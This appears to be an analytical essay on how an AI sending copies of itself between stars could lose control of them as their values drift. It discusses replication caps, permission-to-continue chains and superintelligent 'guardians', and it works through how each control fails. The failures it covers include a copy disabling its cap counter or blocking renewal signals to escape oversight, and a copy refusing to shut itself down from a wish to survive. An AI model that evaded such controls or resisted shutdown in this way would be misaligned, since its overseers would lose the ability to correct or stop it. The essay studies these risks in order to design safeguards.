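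A single bloc could form if values drift slowly and sharing a government saves a lot. Copies could also merge into one bloc if they can inspect each other and combine their goals, or one faction could conquer the others if it has fast ships and a very large lead. A merged bloc would still face the problem the origin started with, because the values of its machines at different stars could drift apart again.

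A federation suits copies that agree about some things and disagree about others, because the best size of territory is different for each shared task. If copies disagree a hundred times less about how to keep an archive than about how to use asteroids, and the two tasks have the same fixed cost, the formula gives the archive a territory ten times as wide. Even weak agreement can make a common project worthwhile. Forethought shows that agents who each value a shared good at a fraction m of what they value their own projects can all gain by funding it together once there are at least 1/m of them. If diverged copies still cared about the origin's observatories 1 per cent as much as about their own aims, a hundred of them would be enough.

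In a model that Spolaore describes, giving a federation's members more local autonomy reduces their incentive to secede only if they already have a good deal of it. Below that level, more autonomy may encourage them to leave. Defence dominance between star systems would make secession hard to prevent, since a centre that can't conquer a system can't force it to stay. A federation would therefore last only if each member continued to prefer membership as its values changed.

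## Selection among diverged copies at the frontier

Two copies that would use 35 and 65 per cent of the loose material around their stars differ equally from the origin, which would use 50 per cent, but they may not end up with equal territory. Suppose each trip between stars takes 100 years, and a typical copy then needs another 100 years to build and launch the next probes. If the 65 per cent copy finishes in 98 years because it has more material, and its descendants do the same, they advance about 1 per cent faster than the rest. The 35 per cent copy probably needs more than 100 years, so its descendants would fall behind.

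Random drift is as likely to make a copy hastier as less hasty. Selection then favours the hastier copies, which take more of the frontier, so the size of a copy's territory depends on the direction in which its values changed as well as how much they changed. In the bacterial colonies described earlier, chance alone decided which of two equally fast strains kept its place at the edge, but a faster strain gains ground steadily.

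### How a small advantage spreads

In *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012), Korolev, Müller and colleagues calculated how quickly a faster strain takes over a colony's edge. They assumed that each strain advances at a constant speed and that neither can enter territory the other occupies. The second assumption would hold for copies of an agent if star systems were very hard to capture.

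Suppose a strain with speed v₁ appears at the edge of a colony that expands at a lower speed v₂. As the colony grows outwards by a small distance dr, the border between the strains shifts sideways through a small angle dφ. The slower strain covers the distance dr. The faster one follows the slanting border, which is longer, and both take the same time:

dr/v₂ = √(dr² + (r dφ)²)/v₁

Solving for dφ and adding up the shifts from R₀, the colony's radius when the faster strain appeared, to a later radius R gives

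φ = √(v₁²/v₂² − 1) × ln(R/R₀)

The faster strain's sector widens by this angle on each side. With a 1 per cent speed advantage, the square root is 0.142. If the radius grows a thousandfold, the logarithm is 6.9, so each side widens by 0.98 radians. The sector then covers 1.96 of the circle's 6.28 radians, or about 31 per cent of the edge. Since the Galaxy's disc is nearly flat, the descendants of a single copy that became 1 per cent faster 50 light years from home could hold almost a third of the frontier at 50,000 light years.

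The share is this large because the border moves sideways at √(v₁² − v₂²), which is 14 per cent of the colony's forward speed even when the variant's speed advantage is only 1 per cent. The share also depends on the variant appearing early. If it appears at 5,000 light years instead of 50, the radius grows only tenfold more and the variant gets about 10 per cent of the edge.

Korolev and colleagues treated only flat colonies, but the same reasoning extends to a sphere. The faster variant occupies a round cap of angular radius φ, which covers (1 − cos φ)/2 of the frontier. The table gives illustrative shares after the radius has grown a thousandfold.

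| Speed advantage | Share of a flat frontier | Share of a spherical frontier | Growth in radius before the variant encloses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3 × 10³⁰ times |
| 1% | 31% | 22% | 4 billion times |
| 5% | 70% | 80% | 18,000 times |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 950 times |

Small advantages matter less in three dimensions than in two, because the area of a small cap is proportional to the square of its angle. But once a variant holds more than half of the frontier, its share is larger on a sphere than it would be on a disc at the same angle.

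The same geometry applies near the speed of light, but no variant can be much faster than the others. If the frontier moves at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, a variant can be at most about 0.1 per cent faster, so it can take at most 2.4 per cent of a sphere by the time the radius has grown a thousandfold. Small gains in speed also take a lot of energy, since a probe needs about three and a half times as much kinetic energy to travel at 99.9 per cent of light speed as at 99 per cent. But if the frontier moves at a tenth of light speed, a variant could travel twice as fast, and it would enclose all the others by the time the radius had grown about sixfold.

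To test the formula, Korolev and colleagues grew ordinary baker's yeast alongside a mutant that grew faster because it lacked a mating system that slows growth. Once the colonies were expanding steadily, the borders between the two strains closely matched the predicted curves. Estimates of the mutant's average advantage ranged from 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the method. The highest came from sectors in round colonies, possibly because the mutant also grew on top of the other strain. The formula leaves out chance, which can eliminate a new variant before it has established a sector.

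The formula also assumes that the variant stays fast. In the example with 100-year stops, the frontier averages a twentieth of the speed of light, so a tenfold expansion from 50 to 500 light years takes 9,000 years. If values take only 1,000 years to drift, many of the hasty copy's descendants will have lost their haste by then. Selection is therefore strongest when copies vary a little but pass on their differences reliably.

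### The race in Hanson's model

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models such a race over a very long time. In the model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at "oases", such as stars, and grow there until they can launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or change enough, and that colonies are independent enough, for different strategies to compete.

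Hanson's main result concerns G, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds:

G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Suppose colonies at the leading edge each founded two others. They could launch a little sooner with fewer seeds, or send their seeds further at greater risk, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This can continue until G falls to 1, so at a stable leading edge only one seed from each oasis survives on average, however many it launches.

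Colonists would therefore put enormous effort into each surviving seed. If every light year carries the same risk and only one plain seed in a trillion survives, a seed that is twice as hard to destroy has a one in a million chance of surviving, so the colony would be willing to spend up to a million times as much on it. Under the same assumption about risk, the colony would not launch seeds until its growth had begun to slow, because until then it gains more by building up resources.

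Colonists who fall behind the leading edge find more oases already taken. They try to catch up, but each generation stays longer at its oasis and lands further behind on average. As the best oases fill up, they accept more kinds but still avoid those where growth would be too slow.

Hanson used the model to ask whether colonists could have passed our solar system without leaving obvious signs. He concluded that they could have left a few oases untouched in a large, quiet region full of resources that are slow to exploit, such as starlight. But the model also predicts a wall of colonising activity at some distance, a shortage of resources that support fast growth, and perhaps abandoned mines or the remains of failed seeds. Nobody has observed that wall, and Hanson acknowledged that the silence could mean that such expansions almost never start.

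The model's most important assumption about an origin's copies is that their values vary. If every copy kept the origin's values, there would be no differences to select among, and a slow expansion would stay slow. If values drift, the model predicts that frontier colonists will become more alike in everything that affects speed, even without contact. They may still differ in everything else, and they may be rivals if each wants its own descendants to win.

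### When a central authority could stop the race

Hanson's 2008 chapter about life in a million years' time, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes what it would take to prevent this outcome. At the extreme, a strong and stable central government would ensure for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, and each colonist would work to prevent wider variation in its neighbours, descendants and future self. If they all wanted to expand slowly, the expansion would be slow.

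The "crucial era" for such coordination begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. As long as the home system is growing or innovating quickly, it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks away. Once growth and innovation slow, later expeditions lose this advantage, and the further they fall behind, the less they can influence the frontier. If enough colonists with different personalities have left by then, the home system can no longer control them with threats and rewards.

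An origin has an advantage over a human government because its copies begin with the same values. If those values favour slow expansion and hardly drift, the copies may meet Hanson's condition without anyone ruling them. But nearly every copy has to comply, because by the table's figures a single lineage that is 5 per cent faster and breaks away 50 light years from home could hold 70 per cent of the frontier at 50,000 light years.

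### Who holds the territory behind the frontier

A large share of the frontier doesn't guarantee a large share of the territory behind it. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes defence dominance, so colonists who stay at an oasis can keep it, and can also spread to deserted oases nearby. Long after the frontier has passed, who holds a region depends mainly on how often each kind of colonist left some members behind.

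Suppose one kind of copy makes up 90 per cent of the frontier but leaves settlers at 1 per cent of its systems, while another makes up 10 per cent and leaves settlers at 20 per cent. The first kind settles 0.9 per cent of all systems and the second settles 2 per cent. If both then spread equally fast into the empty systems, the second ends up with about 69 per cent of the territory.

The race selects against leaving settlers behind, but only weakly, because a lineage can spare a tiny fraction of its resources without losing its place. Hanson therefore expects the settlers' aims to be somewhat arbitrary. A copy at the frontier might have to behave like its competitors while its settled relatives build observatories, preserve comets or do something else. The settlers' aims matter a great deal for territory because most of the volume is eventually far behind the frontier.

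Slower colonists could also follow the first wave and use what it left. In the 1998 paper, Hanson notes that a second wave from the same source, moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would at any given time have reached less than half the volume the first wave had, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. He considers these later waves one of the most serious omissions in his analysis.

A very intense race might also favour cooperation. In his chapter, Hanson suggests that related colonists could form a "thread" from older colonies to the frontier, whose members keep out outsiders and avoid sending seeds to the same oasis. Threads that coordinate well would gradually take a larger share of the frontier. If so, selection would favour some agreement between neighbours, though not necessarily with the origin.

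Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He assumes, among other things, that technology has almost stopped improving and that developing neighbouring oases together brings no gains. If either assumption fails, colonists behind the frontier might overtake those on it, as later settlers on Earth often have.

### Spreading first and pursuing other aims later

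Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that agents with aims other than spreading lose very little if they spread as fast as possible first and pursue those aims later. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether choice or competition will shape the long-term future, Assadi calls this the earliest version of the argument he knows of.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants only to expand and another that wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. A probe already needs a vast store of technical and astronomical data, so instructions to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to that data. Since data makes up a small part of the probe, this might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, which is negligible compared with chance differences such as the uneven spacing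 of stars.

The sector formula supports this conclusion. If a variant with an advantage of one part in a trillion appeared ten light years from home, it would hold about one part in five billion of a spherical frontier at 10 billion light years. The expansion of space limits how far any colonist can go. Without that limit, such an advantage might matter.

This reply works for only one of the two aims of the AI in the running example. A copy can postpone building observatories until nobody nearby is competing for territory. But it can't postpone leaving half of each system untouched, because once it has dismantled a whole system for probes, no untouched half remains. If this restraint adds ten years to each 200-year generation, unrestrained copies go through generations 5 per cent faster. Selection is therefore a much greater threat to aims that constrain how copies expand than to aims about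 what to do with the territory afterwards.

Racing also uses up resources that a patient copy may have wanted later. Shulman accepted that agents with other aims would burn some of these resources for speed, but thought they would stop as unclaimed space ran out and extra speed became less useful. They would have little reason to burn the last systems they reached.

The delay is a problem if values drift. At a twentieth of the speed of light, an expansion takes about a million years to reach 50,000 light years from home, which is a hundred times the 10,000-year divergence time used earlier. An uncorrected copy would probably have forgotten or changed its plan by then. Selection wouldn't preserve the plan either, since a copy that no longer wants observatories competes just as well at the frontier. So postponement works only for copies that can preserve aims they aren't yet acting on.

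### Whether competition stops shaping values

If copies can protect their aims, the argument applies much more widely, because an agent with almost any patient aim could imitate the most competitive strategy and pass its real aim on to its successors. Competition would then affect what agents do during the race but would not determine what they ultimately want.

This depends on how much effort an agent needs to ensure its successors share its values. Suppose one copy spends two years checking each successor, while another accepts any capable successor. If everything else in their 200-year generations is the same, the careless copy's lineage is 1 per cent faster and takes 31 per cent of a flat frontier in a thousandfold expansion. The careless copy can also try promising designs that the careful one rejects for having unpredictable aims. Selection might therefore favour copies that tolerate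 more change in their successors' values, even if it favours no particular aim.

But a lineage that tolerates every change in values will also produce successors that don't care about racing or about having successors. Competition probably favours some checking for such changes, but not perfect checking, and the amount depends on how much the checks slow a lineage down.

Checks such as majority votes and checksums might hardly slow an exact copy, since it could run them during the trip. Redesigned successors are much harder to check, but copies have little reason to redesign anything if technology has stopped improving, as Hanson assumes. His assumption therefore makes it easier to keep values separate from competition. If technology keeps improving, copies have more reason to risk new designs, but the advantage of being first at the frontier is also less secure. Even for exact copies, the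 separation remains doubtful if their values change as they learn.

### Which values competition would favour

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. One of his hypothetical examples is an expansion into space in which agents that use resources for anything except reproduction gradually lose out.

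He identifies three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. For example, someone who chose 70, 70 and 50 per cent would have to accept a probability of at least about 25 per cent. Assadi recommends no particular numbers. His point is that we would need to be very confident in at least one of the conditions to dismiss the possibility.

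Defensive advantage seems the weakest of the three at an open frontier. Hanson's colonists can easily hold the oases they occupy, but they still race because unoccupied oases have no defenders. A copy with a strong defence can live by its own values at home while faster copies take everything it has not yet reached. Defence protects a copy more fully once all the territory has an owner.

Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, is more hopeful about what competition produces. In a keynote talk, he pointed out that plankton remain very diverse even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success. He also argued that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved because groups that cooperate do better than individuals fighting each other, and that competing AIs might therefore develop something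 similar.

Millidge lists conditions for cooperative values to develop. The agents need roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, ways to prevent cheating, memories of past dealings and good communication. Calculating the best moment to cheat must also be too difficult for them, so that general rules such as "do not steal" remain useful. Copies around one star could meet most of these conditions. Copies at the frontier would find it harder, because messages are slow and, in Hanson's model, leading-edge colonies probably have little to do with each other. Cooperative values might therefore flourish in settled systems but have much less influence on the race at the frontier.

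Several commenters on the transcript doubted that the result would be good for anyone outside the group. One objected that machines might form coalitions and trust each other but leave humans out. Another thought that fast, selfish replicators would defeat the more trusting agents before any interesting cooperation began. The origin could be left out just as humans could, since its descendants might be loyal to each other without caring what it had wanted.

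Millidge suggests that how fast AIs diverge and how well they can align their successors will determine how large a realm with coherent values can become. He offers no calculation, but adds that an AI may decide not to send a distant probe if it expects the probe's values to diverge. Among competing copies, this caution would be a disadvantage, because copies that worried less about their successors' values would take the unclaimed systems.

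## What an origin can do before it sends copies out

Before its first launch, the origin can inspect and change every machine that runs its program, but afterwards it can only send messages. It can reduce the risk of divergence by staying at home, limiting how far its copies spread, or sending something along to watch them, though each has drawbacks.

### Staying at home

An origin can avoid losing control of its copies by sending none. Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts that a future world government may ban interstellar colonies for this reason. If that government had brought population growth, economic competition and value drift under control, independent colonies could drop its rules and outcompete everyone who kept them. The government could try to rule the colonies instead, but it could hardly approve every distant decision, and colonists couldn't take part in governing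 as equals without slowing the whole process down.

Hanson says that a single line of descendants that breaks away and keeps expanding can negate successful control of all the others. He expects this problem to get worse as colonies become more numerous, more distant and more advanced.

Suppose each settled system has a one in a million chance per century of starting an expansion that nobody stops. Over a million years, an origin that stays in one system has about a 1 per cent risk of such an expansion. With a hundred systems, the risk is 63 per cent. Martin Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012) puts the number of stars within 100 light years of Earth at about 15,000. An origin that settled them all should expect about 150 such expansions over the same period.

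Staying within 100 light years would work well against gradual drift. At the drift rate used earlier, 1 squared point per century, a copy at that distance moves only about 1.4 points during a round trip, far less than the tolerance of 10. But a breakaway might start suddenly, for example with a persuasive argument or a faulty redesign, and the origin might not hear of it until it was too late to reverse.

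Even a ban on leaving might fail, because the machines around the home star can diverge too. One reader of Hanson's essay pointed out that thousands of people escape from North Korea every year, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. An origin has a better chance of preventing every escape than a government does, because it can build machines that don't want to leave.

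An origin that stays within 100 light years gives up nearly all the territory. By Barlow's figures, that region holds about one in 27 million of the Galaxy's stars. An origin that stays small would also be at a great disadvantage if it met a civilisation that had expanded. Hanson thinks such a meeting might be a billion years away and so might matter little to a government. It should matter more to an agent patient enough to plan an interstellar expansion.

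### Moving as a whole

An origin might eventually have to leave because its star is dying. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, argues that a civilisation in this position should either stay and replace its sun or move all at once. Settlers at another star would be cut off from home and under no obligation to stay in touch. Their ideology and technology might drift, and after a few million years they could return with better weapons to take the home planet. This risk grows with time and the number of separate settlements.

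Harry accepts that spreading out protects a civilisation against a disaster at one star. But he argues that astronomers can predict such disasters, while nobody can predict how a civilisation will develop, and concludes that fragmentation is the greater risk. That doesn't quite follow, because an unpredictable danger can still be small. His scenario also requires settlers to want a rare, Earth-like planet and to be able to capture it. Copies that live on asteroids can find them almost anywhere, and a home system that had kept developing might be very hard to capture.

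Harry estimates that moving ten billion people at a tenth of the speed of light, with everything they need, would take about 10³¹ joules, enough to power his proposed replacement for sunlight for nearly two million years. An AI wouldn't have to take a biosphere, and the 1,000-tonne ship considered earlier could start and stop with about a ten-billionth of that energy. Almost the only reason for an AI to move as a whole, then, is to avoid the risk of fragmentation.

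For a program, though, moving means sending a copy and then deleting the original. If the new star is ten light years away and the origin waits for news of a safe arrival, the two coexist for 110 years. They would typically drift only about 1.5 points apart in that time, so the copy would still be a faithful replacement. But the origin must then shut itself down, and an agent with the goal "that I survive" might refuse.

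### Limits on how far copies can multiply

The origin could let its copies spread but limit how far they go. Barlow suggests embedding limits deep in the software on how many probes each factory can make and how many generations there can be. His probes cross up to 100 light years at a time and need about 1,000 generations to explore the Galaxy, so capping the generations at a much lower number would confine them to a small part of it.

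A cap on replication limits how many copies there are and how far they spread, but it doesn't slow drift in the copies that already exist. It also works only while every line of descent obeys it. Suppose the cap ends the expansion at 200 light years, a region of about 120,000 stars at the density Barlow gives. If each replication has a one in a million chance of disabling the counter that enforces the cap, there is about an 11 per cent chance that at least one does. That lineage would then have everything beyond 200 light years to itself. Majority votes can make accidental damage to the counter far rarer, but they would not stop a copy from removing it on purpose.

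Barlow also proposes using some probes that cannot reproduce. Once a million or so systems are known, each colony that continues the expansion would send out about ten full probes and explore the other stars around it with reduced ones, which lack the equipment to build a factory and eventually run out of fuel. A full probe would follow only if a reduced one found something interesting. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000, and the chance of a runaway lineage should fall by a similar factor. This scheme would suit an origin that wanted only to survey the stars, but not the AI in the running example, which needs factories nearly everywhere because it wants to build observatories out of asteroids.

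He also suggests limiting the probes' intelligence. He thinks they need great skill at narrow tasks, such as identifying the material in an asteroid, but not human-level initiative and judgement. A simpler mind would probably have fewer ways to reconsider its aims, but it would also be worse at handling the unforeseen problems that made the origin delegate.

### Asking for permission to continue

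Barlow wants people on Earth to direct the exploration throughout. The first probes go to between 10 and 100 stars within about 20 light years, at a hundredth of the speed of light. Each later colony reports to, and takes instructions from, the one that founded it. In case humanity dies out or loses interest, he proposes that the first ring of colonies ask Earth every 100 years, "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a yes, those colonies send an order down the chain to stop building reproducing probes.

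Only colonies in the first ring ask Earth directly, so the round trip takes at most 40 years, well within the 1,000-year deadline. If every colony had to ask Earth, a new colony more than 500 light years away would reach the deadline before its first answer could arrive.

The order to stop also has to catch up with the frontier. If the frontier moves at a fraction v of the speed of light and is at distance R when the order leaves home, the order reaches it at

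R/(1 − v)

Barlow's frontier moves at about 0.9 per cent of the speed of light. If the origin sent the order when the frontier was 50,000 light years away, the order would take more than 50,000 years to arrive, but the frontier would advance only about 460 light years in that time. A frontier moving at half the speed of light would be twice as far away when the order arrived as when it was sent, and one moving at 99 per cent would be a hundred times as far.

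The order has to pass through many colonies. At 100 light years per link, a colony 50,000 light years away is at the end of a chain of 500 links. If each link has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing the order on, the order reaches only about 61 per cent of the outermost colonies, and the rest carry on building.

The origin could avoid this by making every colony ask its parent for permission to continue, instead of waiting for an order to stop. If colonies are at most 100 light years apart, each answer takes no more than 200 years, well within the deadline at any distance from the origin. A broken link would then stop the branches beyond it instead of leaving them free to continue. With the same failure rate, 39 per cent of the outermost colonies would stop unnecessarily, which an origin that feared runaway copies might accept.

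But both versions rely on colonies that still want to obey. If uncorrected values take 10,000 years to drift by the tolerance, Barlow's frontier gets only about 90 light years from home in that time, and it takes some 550 divergence times to reach 50,000 light years. Regular instructions could keep the copies loyal for longer, but by the limit derived earlier, direct correction from home works only out to about 5,000 light years. Permission therefore protects well against the death of the origin or a change in its plans, but poorly against copies whose own values have drifted, which are the ones that keep expanding when the others stop.

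### A guardian on every probe

An origin that can't supervise its copies from home could send a supervisor with them. A supplement on space governance to *AI 2040* suggests in passing that every probe sent to colonise another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) that prevents the colony from seizing other people's resources. *AI 2040* is a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for slowing AI research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

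Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea, which it says had circulated among researchers for some time. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a minimal state that only protects people, property and contracts. On Earth, a government can punish a crime after it happens, but if someone conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may take millions of years to find out, and may then decide that a war is not worth fighting. Forethought therefore wants guardians in every inhabited system to prevent a few kinds of harm before they happen.

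A guardian would have these powers:

- It would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in the system. To do so, it might have to watch large industrial projects and check any new superintelligence.
- It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the guardian on board, and could also enforce rules against burning resources in a race.
- It would stop the inhabitants from taking others' property, endangering the rest of the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale.
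- It could enforce agreements between stars, and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects.

If agreements could be enforced, diverged copies would have much less difficulty trusting each other, because a local guardian could check what each copy's computers were running and punish a breach at once.

Guardians watch the copies and limit what a copy can do after its values have drifted, whether the cause was learning, redesign or an ambiguous goal. They don't prevent the drift. In the running example, the origin could have guardians enforce the rule of leaving half of every system untouched, which is the aim most exposed to selection at the frontier, and otherwise let the copies live as they liked.

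Forethought argues that a guardian must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory or endanger everyone else. A guardian sent later might never catch the probe, or might arrive to find a colony strong enough to defeat it.

### What keeps the guardians from diverging

A misaligned guardian would be worse than a misaligned copy, since its makers would have designed it to win any conflict in its system. Forethought's standard is an expected number of failures far below one across all settlements and the whole future. With one guardian in each of a galaxy's 100 billion systems, a million years contains 10¹⁵ guardian-centuries. To keep the expected number of failures over that time at 0.01, each guardian could have at most a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of failing per century.

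Forethought hopes to reach the necessary reliability with backups, error correction and software mathematically proved to follow its specification. Error correction could make ordinary copying errors rare enough. In the earlier example, a majority vote among three versions of the program left about three chances in 10¹⁸ of an error per copy. There is no comparable estimate for design flaws or changes caused by learning.

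A guardian can avoid much of the second problem by learning less than the copy it watches, because it only has to enforce a short list of rules. But it must recognise a disguised weapons programme, perhaps one that a clever copy has been planning for 10,000 years. It might miss such a programme if it can't learn, but letting it learn freely might cause its own values to drift. Forethought suggests waiting to expand until technology is close to its limits, which would help because the copies would have little left to invent.

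Suppose guardians drift with a hundredth of the variance of ordinary copies. Their divergence time would then be a million years instead of 10,000. With direct correction from home, they could stay aligned out to 500,000 light years, enough to cover the Galaxy, while the copies around them would stay aligned with the origin only out to 5,000. One code could then apply across many regions with different values. Without correction, if the expansion moved at a twentieth of the speed of light, about a third of the guardians would be beyond the tolerance by the time they were 50,000 light years out.

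Guardians also have to interpret the rules. They have to decide what counts as property, or as suffering, in minds that nobody had imagined when the rules were written. Guardians at different stars could disagree about what "half" means, just as copies could.

Updates from home could settle such questions. Forethought wants guardians to accept changes from a legitimate authority, for example after everyone has voted for a new prohibition. In a civilisation with a radius of 50,000 light years, the proposal would take 50,000 years to reach the edge, the votes another 50,000 to return, and the result another 50,000 to go out. Because space is expanding, distant settlements will eventually receive no updates. Forethought expects few urgent updates, since it thinks scientists would identify the main dangers before the civilisation began to expand.

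Barlow warns that colonies whose systems can receive updates are more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. A guardian that protected its goals perfectly would reject real updates as well as forged ones. To accept the real ones, a guardian has to want to obey the legitimate authority, and to keep recognising that authority after the people or machines who exercise it have changed.

### Lock-in and surveillance

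Forethought worries that guardians could lock in a bad set of rules for a very long time. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could block moral and social progress. If the rules are too narrow, dangerous actors will find ways around them, and if they are too easy to change, someone may rewrite them. Forethought recommends settling the final version only after long reflection, and argues that a minimal code may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent a catastrophe.

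Surveillance is the other main drawback of living under a guardian. A guardian might have to monitor every large industrial facility to detect superweapons and unauthorised launches. Some people would find life under such a system less valuable, even if it never interfered with them. Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code.

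An expiry date might reduce both drawbacks. Forethought suggests that guardians could switch themselves off once all reachable systems are settled and the galaxies can no longer affect one another, although nothing would then prevent a galaxy from creating enormous suffering within itself. For new institutions on Earth, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends laws that lapse unless renewed. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later.

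Renewal is harder to arrange across light years. If a guardian's authority lapses when no renewal arrives, a copy could free itself by blocking the signal. If the guardian's authority continues until someone cancels it, the lock-in remains. Barlow's permission scheme avoids this difficulty because a colony that receives no signal can't expand.

### One design or several

If all the guardians are identical, one mistake in their design could affect every settled system. Forethought considers using several very different designs that enforce the same code, but points out that each added design is another that could be flawed.

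Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw that leaves every system using it unprotected. If the origin uses one design everywhere, there is a 1 per cent chance that all systems are unprotected. If it divides the systems equally among ten designs, the chance that all ten fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent. Using ten designs is therefore much safer when harms stay within a system, but about ten times as dangerous when a single unprotected system can ruin everything, for example by starting an unstoppable race.

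The origin might do better to put different designs in the same system. If three guardians of different designs watch each star and act by majority, the protection fails only when at least two designs are flawed, which has a probability of about 0.03 per cent. This protects against both kinds of harm better than a single design does. No guardian could be able to overpower another, however, and the vote would not help if the mistake were in the code that all three enforce.

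### Many copies as insurance

The same question of unity arises for the copies. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) compares two ways for something to last indefinitely. It can exist as many independent copies, as living things do, or as a single intelligent system that predicts and avoids dangers.

If a single system has the same chance of destruction every year, however small, its chance of surviving forever is zero. Copies can change this. In Eubanks's example, someone stores data on a drive that has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year, adds another drive every year and replaces any that fail. The chance of losing every drive is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, so the chance that the data survive forever is

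(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 29 per cent

This works only if the drives fail independently. If some event has a one in a million chance each year of destroying all of them, the data's chance of surviving ten million years is below 0.005 per cent, however many drives there are. An origin is exposed to such events if it keeps everything around one star, or if its scattered copies all share a flaw.

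A single system also has to predict its own behavior. Eubanks imagines a machine that has a rule never to destroy itself but can rewrite any of its rules. He shows that no general method can determine, for every such machine, whether it will keep the rule, though engineers may still be able to prove it for particular designs. A united origin therefore has a reason to want backups even if it expects no outside danger.

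However, Eubanks counts it as success if any copy survives. An origin that cares about its values needs a copy that still has them, and the independence that protects copies from a common disaster also lets their values diverge. Suppose the origin sends out ten copies whose values drift independently at the rate used earlier, with no correction. After 100,000 years, each has about a 25 per cent chance of being within tolerance. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one is within tolerance, but at least one is almost certainly outside it.

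Sending ten copies protects well against the loss of the origin's values but is a bad way to keep control. The values survive if even one copy keeps them, while the control that Hanson describes requires every copy to keep them. An origin should therefore send more copies if it mainly fears extinction and fewer if it mainly fears creating a rival. Ideally, accidents would affect the copies independently but their values would not vary independently, for example if the copies were far apart and each had its own archive of the original values.

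Eubanks doubts that anyone can design a satisfactory probe. If a probe can alter its own construction, errors may lead to an evolving population that competes with its makers, but if engineers remove its tendency to mutate, it may be unable to adapt to unexpected conditions. He suggests there may be no "sweet spot" between the two. His doubt seems too pessimistic for a probe that can redesign its tools while protecting its values, but it applies if learning can't be kept from affecting those values.

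### Testing at home first

The origin can test whichever policy it prefers before any copies leave. In a comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a reader suggests increasing people's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system and studying what goes wrong at each step. An origin could do the same with its copies by keeping them around its own star and running the long experiment on separate learning described earlier. If two copies interpreted "half" differently, the origin could correct the goal before launch.

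An origin could also expand in stages. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, *AI 2040* considers distributing 10 per cent of the resources in space immediately, 10 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after a millennium. The essay argues that this would let people fix mistakes between rounds. An origin would similarly settle the nearest stars and watch them for several round trips before going further.

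An origin that waits loses little territory if nobody else is expanding. The reachable part of the universe shrinks so slowly that a delay of 1,000 years loses about one part in 5.5 million of its volume, and a delay of a million years loses less than 0.02 per cent. But if a rival is already on its way, a short delay could deprive the origin of most of the territory it hoped to settle.

### Matching the policy to the cause

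The best policy depends on what the origin expects to go wrong. The table compares policies for an origin that already protects its program against copying errors, which takes few resources whichever policy it chooses.

| Policy | Main cost | Divergence it deals with best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at one star or moving as a whole | Nearly all territory, and no backup elsewhere | Gradual drift, which the origin can correct quickly | One accident or shared flaw can end everything |
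| A cap on generations | Everything beyond the cap | None directly, but fewer copies can diverge | One lineage that removes the cap |
| Permission to continue | Colonies that stop after losing contact | A change in the origin's own plans | Copies that no longer want to obey |
| Guardians | Surveillance, lock-in and a delay before launch | Any change in a copy that leads it to break the code | Flaws or drift in the guardians themselves |
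| Tests at home | Time, and perhaps territory lost to rivals | Ambiguous goals and fast drift | Slow drift and conditions found only at other stars |

None of these policies removes the conflict between copies that each want "that I survive", though guardians could keep the peace between them.

An origin can also combine these policies. It could test its copies at home, send probes that can't reproduce to survey the nearest stars, and then build factories there under renewable permission. It would add guardians before any copy could launch a probe faster than the origin could send a guardian after it. The restrictions come first because the origin can relax one later by sending a message, but it may be unable to impose one on a copy that has already left.
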